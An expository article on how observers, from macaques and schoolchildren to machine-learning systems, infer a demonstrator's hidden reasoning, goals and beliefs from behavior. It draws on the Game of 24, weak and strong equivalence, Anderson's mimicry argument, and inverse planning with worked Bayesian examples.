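# Inferring a Demonstrator's Hidden Cognitive Operations from Observed Behavior

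## What a demonstration shows and what it hides

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill by observing someone or something that already has it. Psychologists study it in adults, children and other animals, and engineers use it to train robots and software. The *demonstrator* is the person, program or model that performs the task, and the *learner* is whoever observes and tries to acquire the skill. The learner sees the demonstrator's behavior, such as a movement, a chess move or a finished proof, but not the *cognitive operations* behind it, such as attending to something, recalling something, comparing options or searching through them. A learner who wants the demonstrator's way of working as well as its results has to infer these operations.

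In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine all four given numbers, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and someone enters (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. They could have arrived at the same key presses by trying one difference after another until two results happened to multiply to 24, or by starting from the target, remembering that 4 × 6 is 24, and looking for ways to make 4 and 6.

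Real players use both routes. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked people to voice their thoughts while they entered answers with on-screen buttons. Most searched forward from the numbers, and players mentioned an intermediate target, usually a pair of factors of 24, in only 9% of the analyzed trials. Button presses alone would not have distinguished the players who mentioned these targets from the rest.

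*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), a paper on getting language models to explore more ideas, prints a written search on these same four numbers that shows how much an answer can leave out. The search opens with 13 − 4, then tries 13 ÷ 10, 9 ÷ 4, 13 ÷ 4 and 13 ÷ 9, none of which leads to a solution. It rounds 13 ÷ 4 up to 3.3, multiplies by 10, and lists 24 as the value of 33 − 9, but this 24 comes from the rounding error, and the search passes over it. It then tries 10 − 4, finds that 13 − 9 supplies the missing 4, and stops. The final line is a product of two differences and includes none of the failed attempts. A record of intermediate steps is called a *trace*, and most demonstrations come without one. A learner who has only the final lines can hope to match the demonstrator's answers (weak equivalence), but has much less evidence for matching the procedure (strong equivalence).

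### Copying a rule without copying a movement

An observer can learn more from a demonstration than the demonstrator's movements. Francys Subiaul and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Imitation in Rhesus Macaques* (2004). They trained two monkeys to touch sets of photographs on a screen in a fixed order, shuffling the photographs' positions at random on every trial. The correct order therefore required different arm movements each time, and a monkey that copied the movements it had just seen would have touched the wrong pictures. Both monkeys learned new orders faster after watching an expert carry them out than entirely by trial and error.

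Since the movements were useless, the macaques must have learned something more abstract from the expert, namely the order of the pictures. *Social learning in humans and other animals*, a review, calls this "cognitive imitation", in which the observer learns a sequence of images rather than a sequence of physical actions. Heyes (2024) explains in *Imitation* that most researchers now reserve "imitation" for copying the form of a body movement and use "emulation" for reproducing the effects of an action on objects. Under that narrower definition of imitation, the macaques did not imitate.

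It is less certain whether the monkeys needed a live demonstrator. Subiaul's team included a ghost control, in which a computer displayed the correct order with no animal performing it, and the monkeys gained nothing from this. However, Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio (2019), in *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, found that three macaques did learn from a computer as well as from a human model. Their monkeys had a different task, learning which of two objects carried a reward, so the two findings do not flatly contradict each other. But they make it harder to argue that the 2004 macaques were reading anything in the expert's mind, since an observer could pick up the order of the pictures from the screen.

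The experiment also leaves open how the expert applied the rule. The expert might have recalled the whole list before its first touch, recalled each picture from the one before it, or stored a rank for every picture and searched the screen for the one ranked next. All three methods produce the same touches in the same order. The student learned the rule from the expert, but it could have settled on any of these methods, regardless of which one the expert used.

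The same gap appears when the demonstrator shows a repeating procedure. In *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, an experimenter placed colored balls into bins in a pattern, such as one red and then two blue, describing each step aloud. After four repetitions the child took over. To continue correctly, the child needs some rule that generates the next step, but that could mean keeping count or just following a rhythm.

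More complicated procedures are hard to pass on. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues had 3,450 people work out how to sort an unknown sequence of numbers and pass their solutions down through 12 generations of participants. Some discovered known sorting algorithms. The complex ones survived when learners could choose whom to learn from.

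### Making thinking visible

A tailor's apprentice can watch the master cut and stitch, and the master can watch the apprentice and correct a bad seam. A pupil watching a teacher solve an equation sees only what the teacher writes on the board. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991) starts from this contrast and develops, for teachers, an idea that Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman set out in a 1989 chapter. In a traditional apprenticeship, the master models the task, supports the apprentice through it, gradually withdraws the support, and coaches throughout. In school subjects, even the modeling fails, because teachers and pupils cannot see each other's thinking. Reading good prose, for instance, does little for a pupil who has no idea how its author produced it. Collins and colleagues proposed that the expert voice the thinking while doing the task, and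 that pupils then practice it aloud themselves.

The mathematical example comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who taught problem solving to college students. The task is to find how the roots of two polynomials, P and Q, are related when they have the same coefficients in reverse order. Thinking aloud, Schoenfeld starts with the general quadratic and gets two expressions that share a numerator, which does not seem to lead anywhere. He tries the linear case and finds reciprocal roots, but dismisses it as too simple. Then he picks quadratics that factor easily. The first, (x + 2)(x + 3), has roots −2 and −3, and its reversed partner has roots −1/2 and −1/3. Another example shows the same pattern, and he conjectures that the roots are always reciprocals. The proof takes a few lines. If r is a root of P, and n is the degree, then Q(1/r) = P(r)/rⁿ = 0.

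A student who read only the proof would find no quadratics or false starts in it. *Cognitive Apprenticeship* points out that textbook solutions generally give the successful path and omit the dead ends. For this reason, Schoenfeld also invited students to bring him hard problems at the start of class, and he sometimes floundered in front of them.

However, voicing the steps does not reveal all of an expert's thinking. *Modeling Expertise*, a chapter from the National Academies Press that reviews this research, distinguishes the operations an expert carries out from the reasons for choosing them. Schoenfeld announces that his first pair of roots offers nothing he can "push or that'll generalize", but he does not explain how he knew. Spotting a promising pattern depends on patterns already in memory, which he does not, and perhaps could not, put into words. The chapter still judges this kind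 of teaching far better than giving students a worked solution and leaving them to work out how someone arrived at it.

The classroom results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Collins and colleagues cite a reading program in which teacher and pupils took turns asking questions about a text, summarizing it, predicting what came next and clearing up difficulties. In a pilot study, poor readers' scores on comprehension tests rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. The program combined modeling with coaching and support, and *Modeling Expertise* concedes that nobody knows which of these matters most. The higher scores also do not show that the pupils had come to think as the teacher did.

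### Four things a learner may infer

"Learning how the demonstrator did it" can mean learning at least four different things. The *action rule* specifies what to do in which circumstances. The *goal* is the outcome the demonstrator was trying to bring about. *What the demonstrator attended to* is the set of features of the situation on which the action depended. The *reasoning steps* are the sequence of operations that led from those features and that goal to the action.

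In an example from *Modeling Expertise*, a trainee watches an expert repair a machine. A warning light is flashing, a dial is off and an alarm is sounding. The expert checks the power supply, swaps a circuit board and resets a gauge. The expert evidently wants the machine to work, but the action rule is unclear. Each symptom may have its own remedy, so that a flashing light always calls for a check of the power supply, or the three remedies may belong together and apply only when all three symptoms occur. The trainee also can't tell whether the expert paid attention to the light's flashing or its yellow color, or whether the expert reasoned through the symptoms one by one or recognized a familiar type of fault and recalled the standard repair.

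These differences matter when the machine fails in a new way. If the alarm stays silent and another symptom appears instead, a trainee who learned one remedy per symptom will still check the power supply and swap the board, but one who learned the combined rule will do neither and may not know what to do instead. Both trainees learned rules that fit the original demonstration equally well.

*Representational exchange in human social learning*, by Charley Wu, Natalia Vélez and Fiery Cushman, draws a similar distinction in psychology. A learner can copy the demonstrator's actions without understanding why they work, infer the value the demonstrator placed on each action, or infer the demonstrator's beliefs about the world and the rewards they were after. The options that take more computation give the learner more flexible knowledge. Copying (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) takes almost no computation but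 doesn't help with the next four numbers. Knowing that the player wanted 24 is more useful. But even a learner who has correctly inferred the player's goal and beliefs would still have to infer the reasoning steps, such as whether the player worked forward from the numbers or backward from 4 × 6.

### Terms from probability and machine learning

Methods for inferring hidden steps rely on the idea of a *policy*, a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. Researchers write it π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. In the Game of 24, *s* could be the four numbers plus whatever the player has entered so far, and *a* could be the next key they press.

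*Behavior cloning* is the most direct way to learn a policy from a demonstrator. The learner collects pairs of situations and actions, then adjusts its policy to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, in practice by maximizing the sum of log π(a | s) over all the pairs. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) lists several preconditions for inferring a policy directly from observed pairs: the observer and mentor must share the same rewards and be capable of the same actions, and the observer must see complete and unambiguous sequences, including the mentor's choice of action. Even when these conditions hold, the quantity that behavior cloning maximizes contains only situations and actions, so two clones that assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions get the same score even if they compute those probabilities differently.

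A *latent variable* is a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes and that the learner must infer from what is observable. Let z stand for the player's route, either forward search or aiming for 4 × 6. The probability of an action is then a sum over the routes:

P(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) × P(a | s, z).

Behavior cloning estimates the left-hand side of the equation. Learning about the demonstrator's thinking requires the terms on the right-hand side, but many different combinations of those terms have the same sum.

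A learner can use *Bayes' rule* to work out how far to revise a belief about z after seeing some data. The probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Data therefore helps only to the extent that the competing hypotheses predict it differently. The example below uses 9% as the prior for aiming at a product, borrowed from the share of trials in which players voiced an intermediate target. If both routes make the observed key presses equally likely, the probability stays at 9%. Suppose instead, for illustration, that players who aim for 4 × 6 are twice as likely to enter the bracket worth 4 first. Seeing (13 − 9) come first would then raise the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.91), or about 17%.

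In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns without a demonstrator by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting its policy toward the actions that earned more. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched reinforcement-learning agents and then described how the agents were learning. They tended to attribute goals to the agents and to describe them as actively weighing options, much as a person would. Vélez, Wu and Cushman (2022), in *Representational exchange in social learning*, allow that an observer may credit a demonstrator with beliefs and planning it never had, and that this can still help the observer learn. Such an account may be enough for someone who only wants the skill, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the demonstrator actually works.

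A *language model* is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When those examples are demonstrations, fine-tuning is behavior cloning with words as the actions. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate steps a model writes out before giving its answer, so it is a trace in the sense above. *Distillation* trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which may include chains of thought.

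When a student model is distilled from a teacher's written reasoning, the observed behavior includes steps that a human player would have kept private. For example, a teacher might write that it needs a 4 and a 6, find them in 13 − 9 and 10 − 4, and multiply. A student trained on this text learns to produce the sentence about needing a 4 and a 6 as well as the answer. The computation that produced the sentence is still hidden, just as the player's search was hidden when only the key presses were visible.

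## When two processes count as the same, and what behavior can prove

Two systems are *weakly equivalent* when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* when they also reach those outputs by the same procedure. A theory can therefore match what people say and still be wrong about how they come to say it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychologist's side of a conversation by fitting the user's sentences into templates. Weizenbaum had not built ELIZA to understand language, but some users were hard to convince that it was not human. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* (Dawson, 2022) uses ELIZA to explain why weak equivalence does not satisfy psychologists.

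Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a simpler case from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It may be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it may be computing the same product and then adding 2n − n. The product is zero for the inputs 1 to 5 and 120 for the input 6. The two programs always give the same outputs, which makes them weakly equivalent, but only the second doubles 6 to 12 along the way. Buller counts weakly equivalent procedures as strongly equivalent only if every intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the counterparts occur in the same order. These programs are not strongly equivalent, because nothing in the first corresponds to the 12 in the second.

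### Which steps count as primitive

To match states one by one, we have to agree on what counts as a single step. In the Game of 24, an adult may recall the answer to 13 − 9, while a child may count up from 9. They have followed the same procedure if subtraction is a single step, but not if each count is a step. Dawson therefore requires strongly equivalent systems to share both an algorithm and an *architecture*, the basic operations from which the algorithm is built, like the built-in commands of a programming language.

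Theories of the mind differ on what these operations are. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) compares several. In some, the basic operation is a rule that fires when its condition matches something in memory. In others, it is a weighted link between simple units, or a measure of similarity between stored episodes. So two theorists could watch the same player do a subtraction and break it into different steps.

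Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, proposed identifying the primitives by testing experimentally whether operations are *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals cannot alter how they work. Dawson illustrates this with studies of mental images. Stephen Kosslyn had people memorize a map, picture it, and scan from one place to another on it. Longer distances took longer, as if mental images had spatial extent built in. Liam Bannon suspected that the instructions caused this, because telling people to press a button when they "arrived" implied that the journey should take time. When Bannon asked only for the compass direction of one place from the other, the effect of distance disappeared. By Pylyshyn's criterion, the link between distance and time is therefore not part of the architecture.

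The same test could apply to the Game of 24. Telling players that every answer is a product would presumably change what they try first, in which case the order of their search is not a primitive. If telling them this did not change how fast they recall that 4 × 6 is 24, that recall would remain a candidate primitive, though some other change of belief might still affect it and rule it out.

### Difficulty, errors and intermediate states

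Since outputs cannot establish strong equivalence, psychologists look for side effects of the processing. Pylyshyn's 1984 book, which Dawson follows, describes three kinds of evidence: the relative difficulty of different problems, the mistakes people make, and the intermediate states they pass through.

Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s are the standard example of relative difficulty. Participants saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and said whether it had been on the list. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that people check the digits one at a time. If they stopped on finding a match, they would check about half the list on average before saying "yes", so each extra digit would slow a "yes" half as much as a "no". Sternberg found the same slowdown for both answers and concluded that people check the whole list even after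 finding a match.

In the Game of 24, suppose a player works backward from the target and always tries 4 × 6 before 3 × 8. This player should be slower on sets that need a 3 and an 8 than on sets that need a 4 and a 6. A player who searches forward, combining numbers until something works, has no reason to prefer either pair and should take about as long on both kinds of set, provided that the right combinations come equally early in the search. But a forward searcher who spots a 4 and a 6 more readily than a 3 and an 8 would show the same slowdown, so the slowdown would count against only some kinds of forward search.

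Buller raises a more general difficulty. Experiments measure how long a calculation takes, but a theory of arithmetic gives only its steps. A theory that assigns more steps to the quicker problem can still fit the measured times if those steps run faster in the brain. To predict times, the theory also needs an account of how long each step takes, which Buller thinks must come from neuroscience.

Mistakes can point to particular operations. Dawson and a colleague found that people mistook the letter E for F or L more often than the reverse. This makes sense if people recognize letters by accumulating strokes, because missing one horizontal stroke turns an E into an F. In the Game of 24, a player working backward might enter 4 × (10 − 4), which makes 24 but uses the 4 twice. A forward searcher running out of time might settle for 4 × 9 − 13, which makes 23 and leaves out the 10. But Buller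 points out that wrong answers are outputs too. If two theories both match everything a player would enter, including mistakes, then the mistakes can't distinguish between them. Mistakes can only rule out theories that were not weakly equivalent to the player.

The classic study of intermediate states is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They had a participant think aloud, drew the transcript as a graph of 238 states of knowledge, inferred 14 rules for moving between states, and turned the rules into a program. The program matched the graph closely, accounting for about 80% of it. But Newell and Simon had derived the rules from the same transcript, so the figure measures how well the rules fit that transcript, not how well they predict new behavior.

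A Game of 24 player's key presses, like their speech, may reveal intermediate states. The set 4, 9, 10, 13 has another solution, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). Someone who enters "4 ×" and then pauses is probably trying to make 6 from the remaining numbers. Even an accurate remark such as "I need a 6" would not identify the elementary steps, as Buller observes of verbal reports in general, because many different sequences of steps could lead to the same remark.

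All three kinds of evidence are better at ruling procedures out than at proving one correct. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the common argument in computational neuroscience that if a neural network's behavior or internal activity correlates with human data, the network does what humans do. They object that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so a good fit is necessary but not sufficient to show this. They also find that researchers apply the argument selectively. Researchers who infer human-like vision from a network's success on ordinary photographs ought to withdraw the inference when the network misclassifies a doctored picture of a panda as a gibbon, but they tend to conclude that the network needs adjusting.

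### Validity, faithfulness and fidelity

The quality of a system's trace of its steps is easy to confuse with the similarity between its procedure and the demonstrator's. A trace is *valid* if each step follows correctly from the problem and the earlier steps. It is *faithful* if it reflects the computation of the system that produced it. A learner has *fidelity to the demonstrator* if its procedure matches the one the demonstrator used.

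A student program's written trace can be valid, the trace can describe what the program did, and the program's process can match the demonstrator's. Any one of these can hold while the others fail. Suppose a demonstrator makes 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13 by trying one difference after another. A student program that has memorized the answer might look it up and then print a derivation that works back from 4 × 6. The derivation is valid, but the program did none of the steps it describes, and looking up an answer is a different process from the demonstrator's search.

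Another student reaches 24 through the rounding error described earlier, which treats 13 ÷ 4 as 3.3, and logs each operation as it goes. Its log is faithful but not valid, because 13 ÷ 4 is 3.25, and the demonstrator did not use division.

Fidelity can also occur without a correct explanation or an accurate report. A student might try the differences in exactly the demonstrator's order, and so work just as the demonstrator does, but then explain that 4 × 9 is 34 and that taking away 10 leaves 24. This explanation gets the arithmetic wrong and misreports what the student did.

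Anyone who has the problem and the trace can check validity. Checking faithfulness also requires evidence about the computation that produced the trace, and checking fidelity requires evidence about both the learner's procedure and the demonstrator's. Fidelity is strong equivalence between learner and demonstrator, so any claim of fidelity also depends on which steps count as primitive.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

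In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how people store mental images. Some believed the format was picture-like, while others believed that people store abstract statements, or *propositions*, in the same format they use for verbal knowledge. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could not settle the question. Experiments always test a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and a change in the processes can offset a change in the representation.

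The argument starts from any theory that fits the data. In that theory, an encoding process E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a transformation T turns that into another representation, and a decoding process D turns the result into a response, so the response is D(T(E(S))).

Now choose a different format, and a rule f that translates each representation from the old format into the new one. The rule must be one-to-one, so that no distinction is lost, and there must be a way to compute the reverse translation, f⁻¹. Anderson then defines new processes, marked with asterisks, that work on the new format:

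E*(S) = f(E(S))

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The new transformation translates back into the old format, does what the old transformation did, and translates forward again. When the whole system runs, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, which leaves

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))).

The two systems give the same response to every stimulus. If each new step takes as long as the old step it replaces, they also have the same reaction times.

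In an experiment Anderson discusses, people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed, and they take longer the further the letter is from upright. A picture theory can explain this delay with a grid of filled and empty cells that the mind rotates in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind instead stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles. Taken literally, the construction requires the mind to convert the list into a grid, rotate the grid and convert it back. But rotation changes only the angles in the list, so the propositional theory can predict the same delay if the mind adjusts them a little at a time.

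This construction preserves the order of the steps. Every state of the grid has one counterpart in the list, so at this level of detail the two theories meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence. They differ only under the stricter definition, which also requires the same primitives. The argument is therefore mainly about the format of a demonstrator's thoughts. It does not by itself show that a player who works back from 4 × 6 could instead be trying differences, because the mimic must pass through a counterpart of every state, including the state of looking for a 6.

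### Replies from efficiency and timing

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth rejected the assumption that an invertible translation links the states of rival theories, and argued that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively.

Timing is another possible objection to the construction. Taken literally, T* performs three operations where T performs one, so it has to work faster to finish in the same time. Anderson accepted this, but thought too little was known about the brain to rule out the extra speed. He also thought that a simpler T* can usually be found, as it can for the rotated letter.

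Efficiency is a more promising way to choose, and Anderson took it seriously. Programming languages provide arrays for grid-like data because handling such data as lists is much slower. Some experiments suggested that people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones, but take longer to match more complex verbal material. A theory with a single format could reproduce this only by supposing that the mind deliberately processes words more slowly than it could, which Anderson found hard to believe. He thought such evidence might show whether people use one format or several, though it would not show what the formats are.

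People may not think efficiently. Buller cites Sternberg's finding that people keep checking a list after they have found the digit they wanted. If people waste effort on something so basic, a procedure's wastefulness is weak evidence that they don't use it.

Pylyshyn proposes restricting what a theorist may adjust. Mimicry works because the theorist can change the processes whenever the representation changes. If separate experiments had already established which operations are primitive and how they behave, the theorist could no longer alter them to make a rival theory fit the behavior.

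Sternberg's result shows how much depends on such independent knowledge. Suppose that comparing one digit takes w units of work, and that the mind can do C units per second. A *serial* search handles one digit at a time, so each comparison takes w/C seconds and a list of n digits takes nw/C. A *parallel* search starts all n comparisons together and divides the capacity equally among them, so each gets C/n units per second and they all finish after nw/C seconds. Both searches therefore take w/C seconds longer for each extra digit. The rising reaction times rule out a parallel search with unlimited capacity, but not one that divides a fixed capacity among the comparisons.

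Varma reports that theorems of this kind cover serial and parallel control as well as symbolic and spatial representations, and that they undercut attempts to choose between architectures by comparing their performance with people's. But the two searches differ while they are running: halfway through, a serial searcher has finished with half the digits and not started on the rest, whereas a parallel searcher is halfway through all of them. An experimenter who could interrupt the search and find out what the person knew at that moment could tell them apart, although a theorist might then propose a third kind of search that also fits the new data.

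### Why behavior does not reveal a reward

A related problem arises for a demonstrator's goals. Researchers who want machines to serve human preferences often try to infer them from what people do. They represent these preferences as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the observed policy, the pair (p, R) fits the evidence whenever p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

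Suppose a Game of 24 player always enters a correct solution. Perhaps this player wants to solve the puzzles and is good at getting what they want. They might equally want to fail, and be so perversely irrational that they always choose the action that serves this aim worst. Or they might enter correct solutions regardless of what they want. For the perverse planner, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. It follows that

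(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The indifferent planner outputs π whatever reward it receives, so it fits the evidence when paired with any reward function. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. A machine that tried to serve this player could go badly wrong, because whatever it did, its shortfall on some reward function would be at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation, does not reliably identify the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. On this measure, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are almost equally simple, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. An even simpler pair combines the indifferent planner, which just outputs π, with a reward of zero everywhere. Any pair that fits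 the evidence must contain enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself, and this one adds almost nothing to that minimum.

A realistic account of a person has to add a good deal, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore tends to favor the empty explanation over the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but leave it as a conjecture. They prove the results about the perverse and indifferent planners for any programming language that can express the necessary operations briefly. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem either.

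Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add *normative assumptions*, which observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. A familiar example is that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong because human errors are systematic. They infer that people already share some normative assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is acting irrationally.

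### What carries over to reasoning steps

The theorem is about rewards, not reasoning steps. Its planner is only a mapping from rewards to policies, so two players who would make the same moves for every reward have the same planner, even if one works forward from the numbers and the other backward from the target.

Compensation does carry over, because an observer sees the joint product of two hidden things, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other, as with Anderson's representations and processes. One can also reasonably doubt that someone used the shortest procedure that fits their answers. But the sign flip has no counterpart, because nobody can negate a forward search and get another search that produces the same key presses. In the theorem, the observer also has only the policy, whereas someone studying reasoning may have response times, half-finished entries or access to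 the inside of the system. These can rule out a procedure that the answers alone would allow.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which knowing the steps of someone's reasoning would reveal her goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may have estimated from the cards that she would probably win, and want the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's manner that she would probably lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithms behind it differ, so anyone who could read the algorithm could tell what she wanted, provided they knew that its variables mean what their names suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that interpreting whatever serves as symbols in a human brain poses the same problem.

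### Whether there is always a fact about the procedure

If no behavior could ever distinguish two procedures, one might conclude that there is no fact about which one a system used. Flanagan was willing to accept both the plain and the roundabout program as genuine explanations of the computer's outputs. Anderson had some sympathy with the idea that the difference between two theories is almost meaningless once their operations correspond step by step.

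Buller objects that the two programs imply incompatible things about what happens inside the computer. One implies that the machine doubles the 6 to 12, which an engineer could check by looking inside. Similarly, Anderson concluded only that behavior could not settle the dispute over mental images, and allowed that direct observation of the brain might. So an outside observer's inability to tell two procedures apart is a poor reason to think they are the same.

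However, the answer can depend on the level of description. A programmer might write 2n − n, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, might simplify this to n. The source code then contains the roundabout procedure, but the machine never computes 2n. The question of which procedure the computer used therefore has one definite answer for the source code and a different one for the machine instructions.

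A person may also not use the same process every time. Someone might recall the answer to 13 − 9 on Monday and count up from 9 on Tuesday. Such a person uses a definite process on each occasion but has no single process for subtracting in general.

Primitive operations are the most plausible place to say that there is no further fact about which process occurred. If recalling that 4 × 6 is 24 is a basic operation, it has no smaller cognitive steps, so two theories that break it into different steps are both wrong. Neuroscientists can still ask how the brain carries out the recall, but the answer will describe a physical mechanism, not a procedure the player followed. For processes built from primitives, there is still a fact about whether the player was looking for a 6 or trying differences, even when we can't tell from the key presses.

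## Inferring goals, beliefs and planning effort from actions

Someone who walks past an open café to reach another one further away probably prefers the second café. This inference assumes that people seldom walk further than they need to. *Inverse planning* turns such reasoning into a calculation. It uses a planner, an explicit procedure that takes a goal, some beliefs and perhaps a limit on planning effort, and produces actions. The observer runs the planner with each candidate combination of these inputs, calculates how probable it makes the demonstrator's actions, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely combination.

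Behavior cloning has no planner, so a policy trained on demonstrations of someone turning right toward a door will still turn right at that spot after the door is moved to the left. An observer who inferred that the person wanted to reach the door can plan a new route.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* also works backward from behavior, but it infers a reward function. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, explain that it always needs an assumption about planning because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, many pairs of reward and planner fit the same behavior. The standard assumption is that people add up rewards over the whole future. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, use "inverse planning"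 for the approach that also models the demonstrator's computations, such as how far ahead they look. Others use the terms more loosely: Kim and colleagues estimate how far ahead people look and call it inverse reinforcement learning, and a review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats models that infer beliefs as extensions of inverse reinforcement learning.

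### Two steps along a corridor

Suppose a demonstrator stands in a corridor, with goal A three squares to the right and goal B three squares to the left. The observer considers both goals equally likely. A step right leaves the demonstrator two squares from A and four from B, and a step left does the reverse.

To learn anything from a step, the observer needs to know how reliably the demonstrator takes the cheaper option. Most work in this area uses the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, write it as

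P(a | s, g) = exp(−β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, a′, g)).

Here Q(s, a, g) is the cost of the best plan for reaching goal g after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every available action a′. The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the action with the lowest Q. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose that action.

With β = 1, someone who wants A steps right with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), which is 0.88, and someone who wants B does so with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule for a series of actions is

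P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g).

The two goals started out equally likely, so one step right gives A a probability of 0.88. From the next square, stepping right again makes the route to A 2 steps shorter than stepping left would, and the route to B 2 steps longer, just as before. The second step therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, e² (about 7.4), and raises the probability of A to 0.98. A step back to the left would return it to 0.88.

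These figures depend heavily on β. If β were 0.1, the first step would raise the probability of A only to 0.55, and if it were 3, to 0.998. The observer's confidence after a single step therefore depends mostly on how competent they assume the demonstrator to be.

People seem to make similar calculations when deciding whether a demonstrator is worth watching. In Ying and colleagues' treasure hunt, players needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They could either explore or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player who knew which wizard had it. On one map, people watched for about three steps, until the other player made a revealing turn. With two more wizards on the same map, people watched for seven steps, because the route took longer to single out one wizard. A model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the penalty for watching against the penalty for exploring predicted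 how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83 across maps.

### Inferring beliefs and percepts as well

In the corridor, the demonstrator knows where everything is. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied what observers infer when the demonstrator may be wrong about where things are. Their participants watched a triangle, representing a hungry student, move around a simple map. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from the office, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

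Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck in the far spot, although none appears on the map. Other explanations fit the path badly, because a student who liked Korean food best would have had no reason to walk on, and one who liked Lebanese food best would have stayed at the far spot.

To reproduce such judgments, Baker and colleagues split the probability of an action into three parts. Let S be the situation, V what the student sees, B₀ and B₁ the student's beliefs before and after seeing it, D the student's desires, and A the action. Then

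P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

The rightmost factor is the observer's prior. The student sees whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs rationally, and then picks an action by the Boltzmann rule, with a small penalty for every step. Because the factors are multiplied, conclusions about desires and beliefs constrain each other.

Across the 73 scenarios in the first experiment, the model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which mattered. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are reached 0.72 for desires but had no correlation with people's ratings of beliefs. A version with no penalty for walking did about as badly. An alternative model without mental states, which weighted the student's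 movements toward and away from each truck, reached 0.77 for beliefs, about the same as the full model, but only 0.62 for desires. Its ten weights were fitted to the data.

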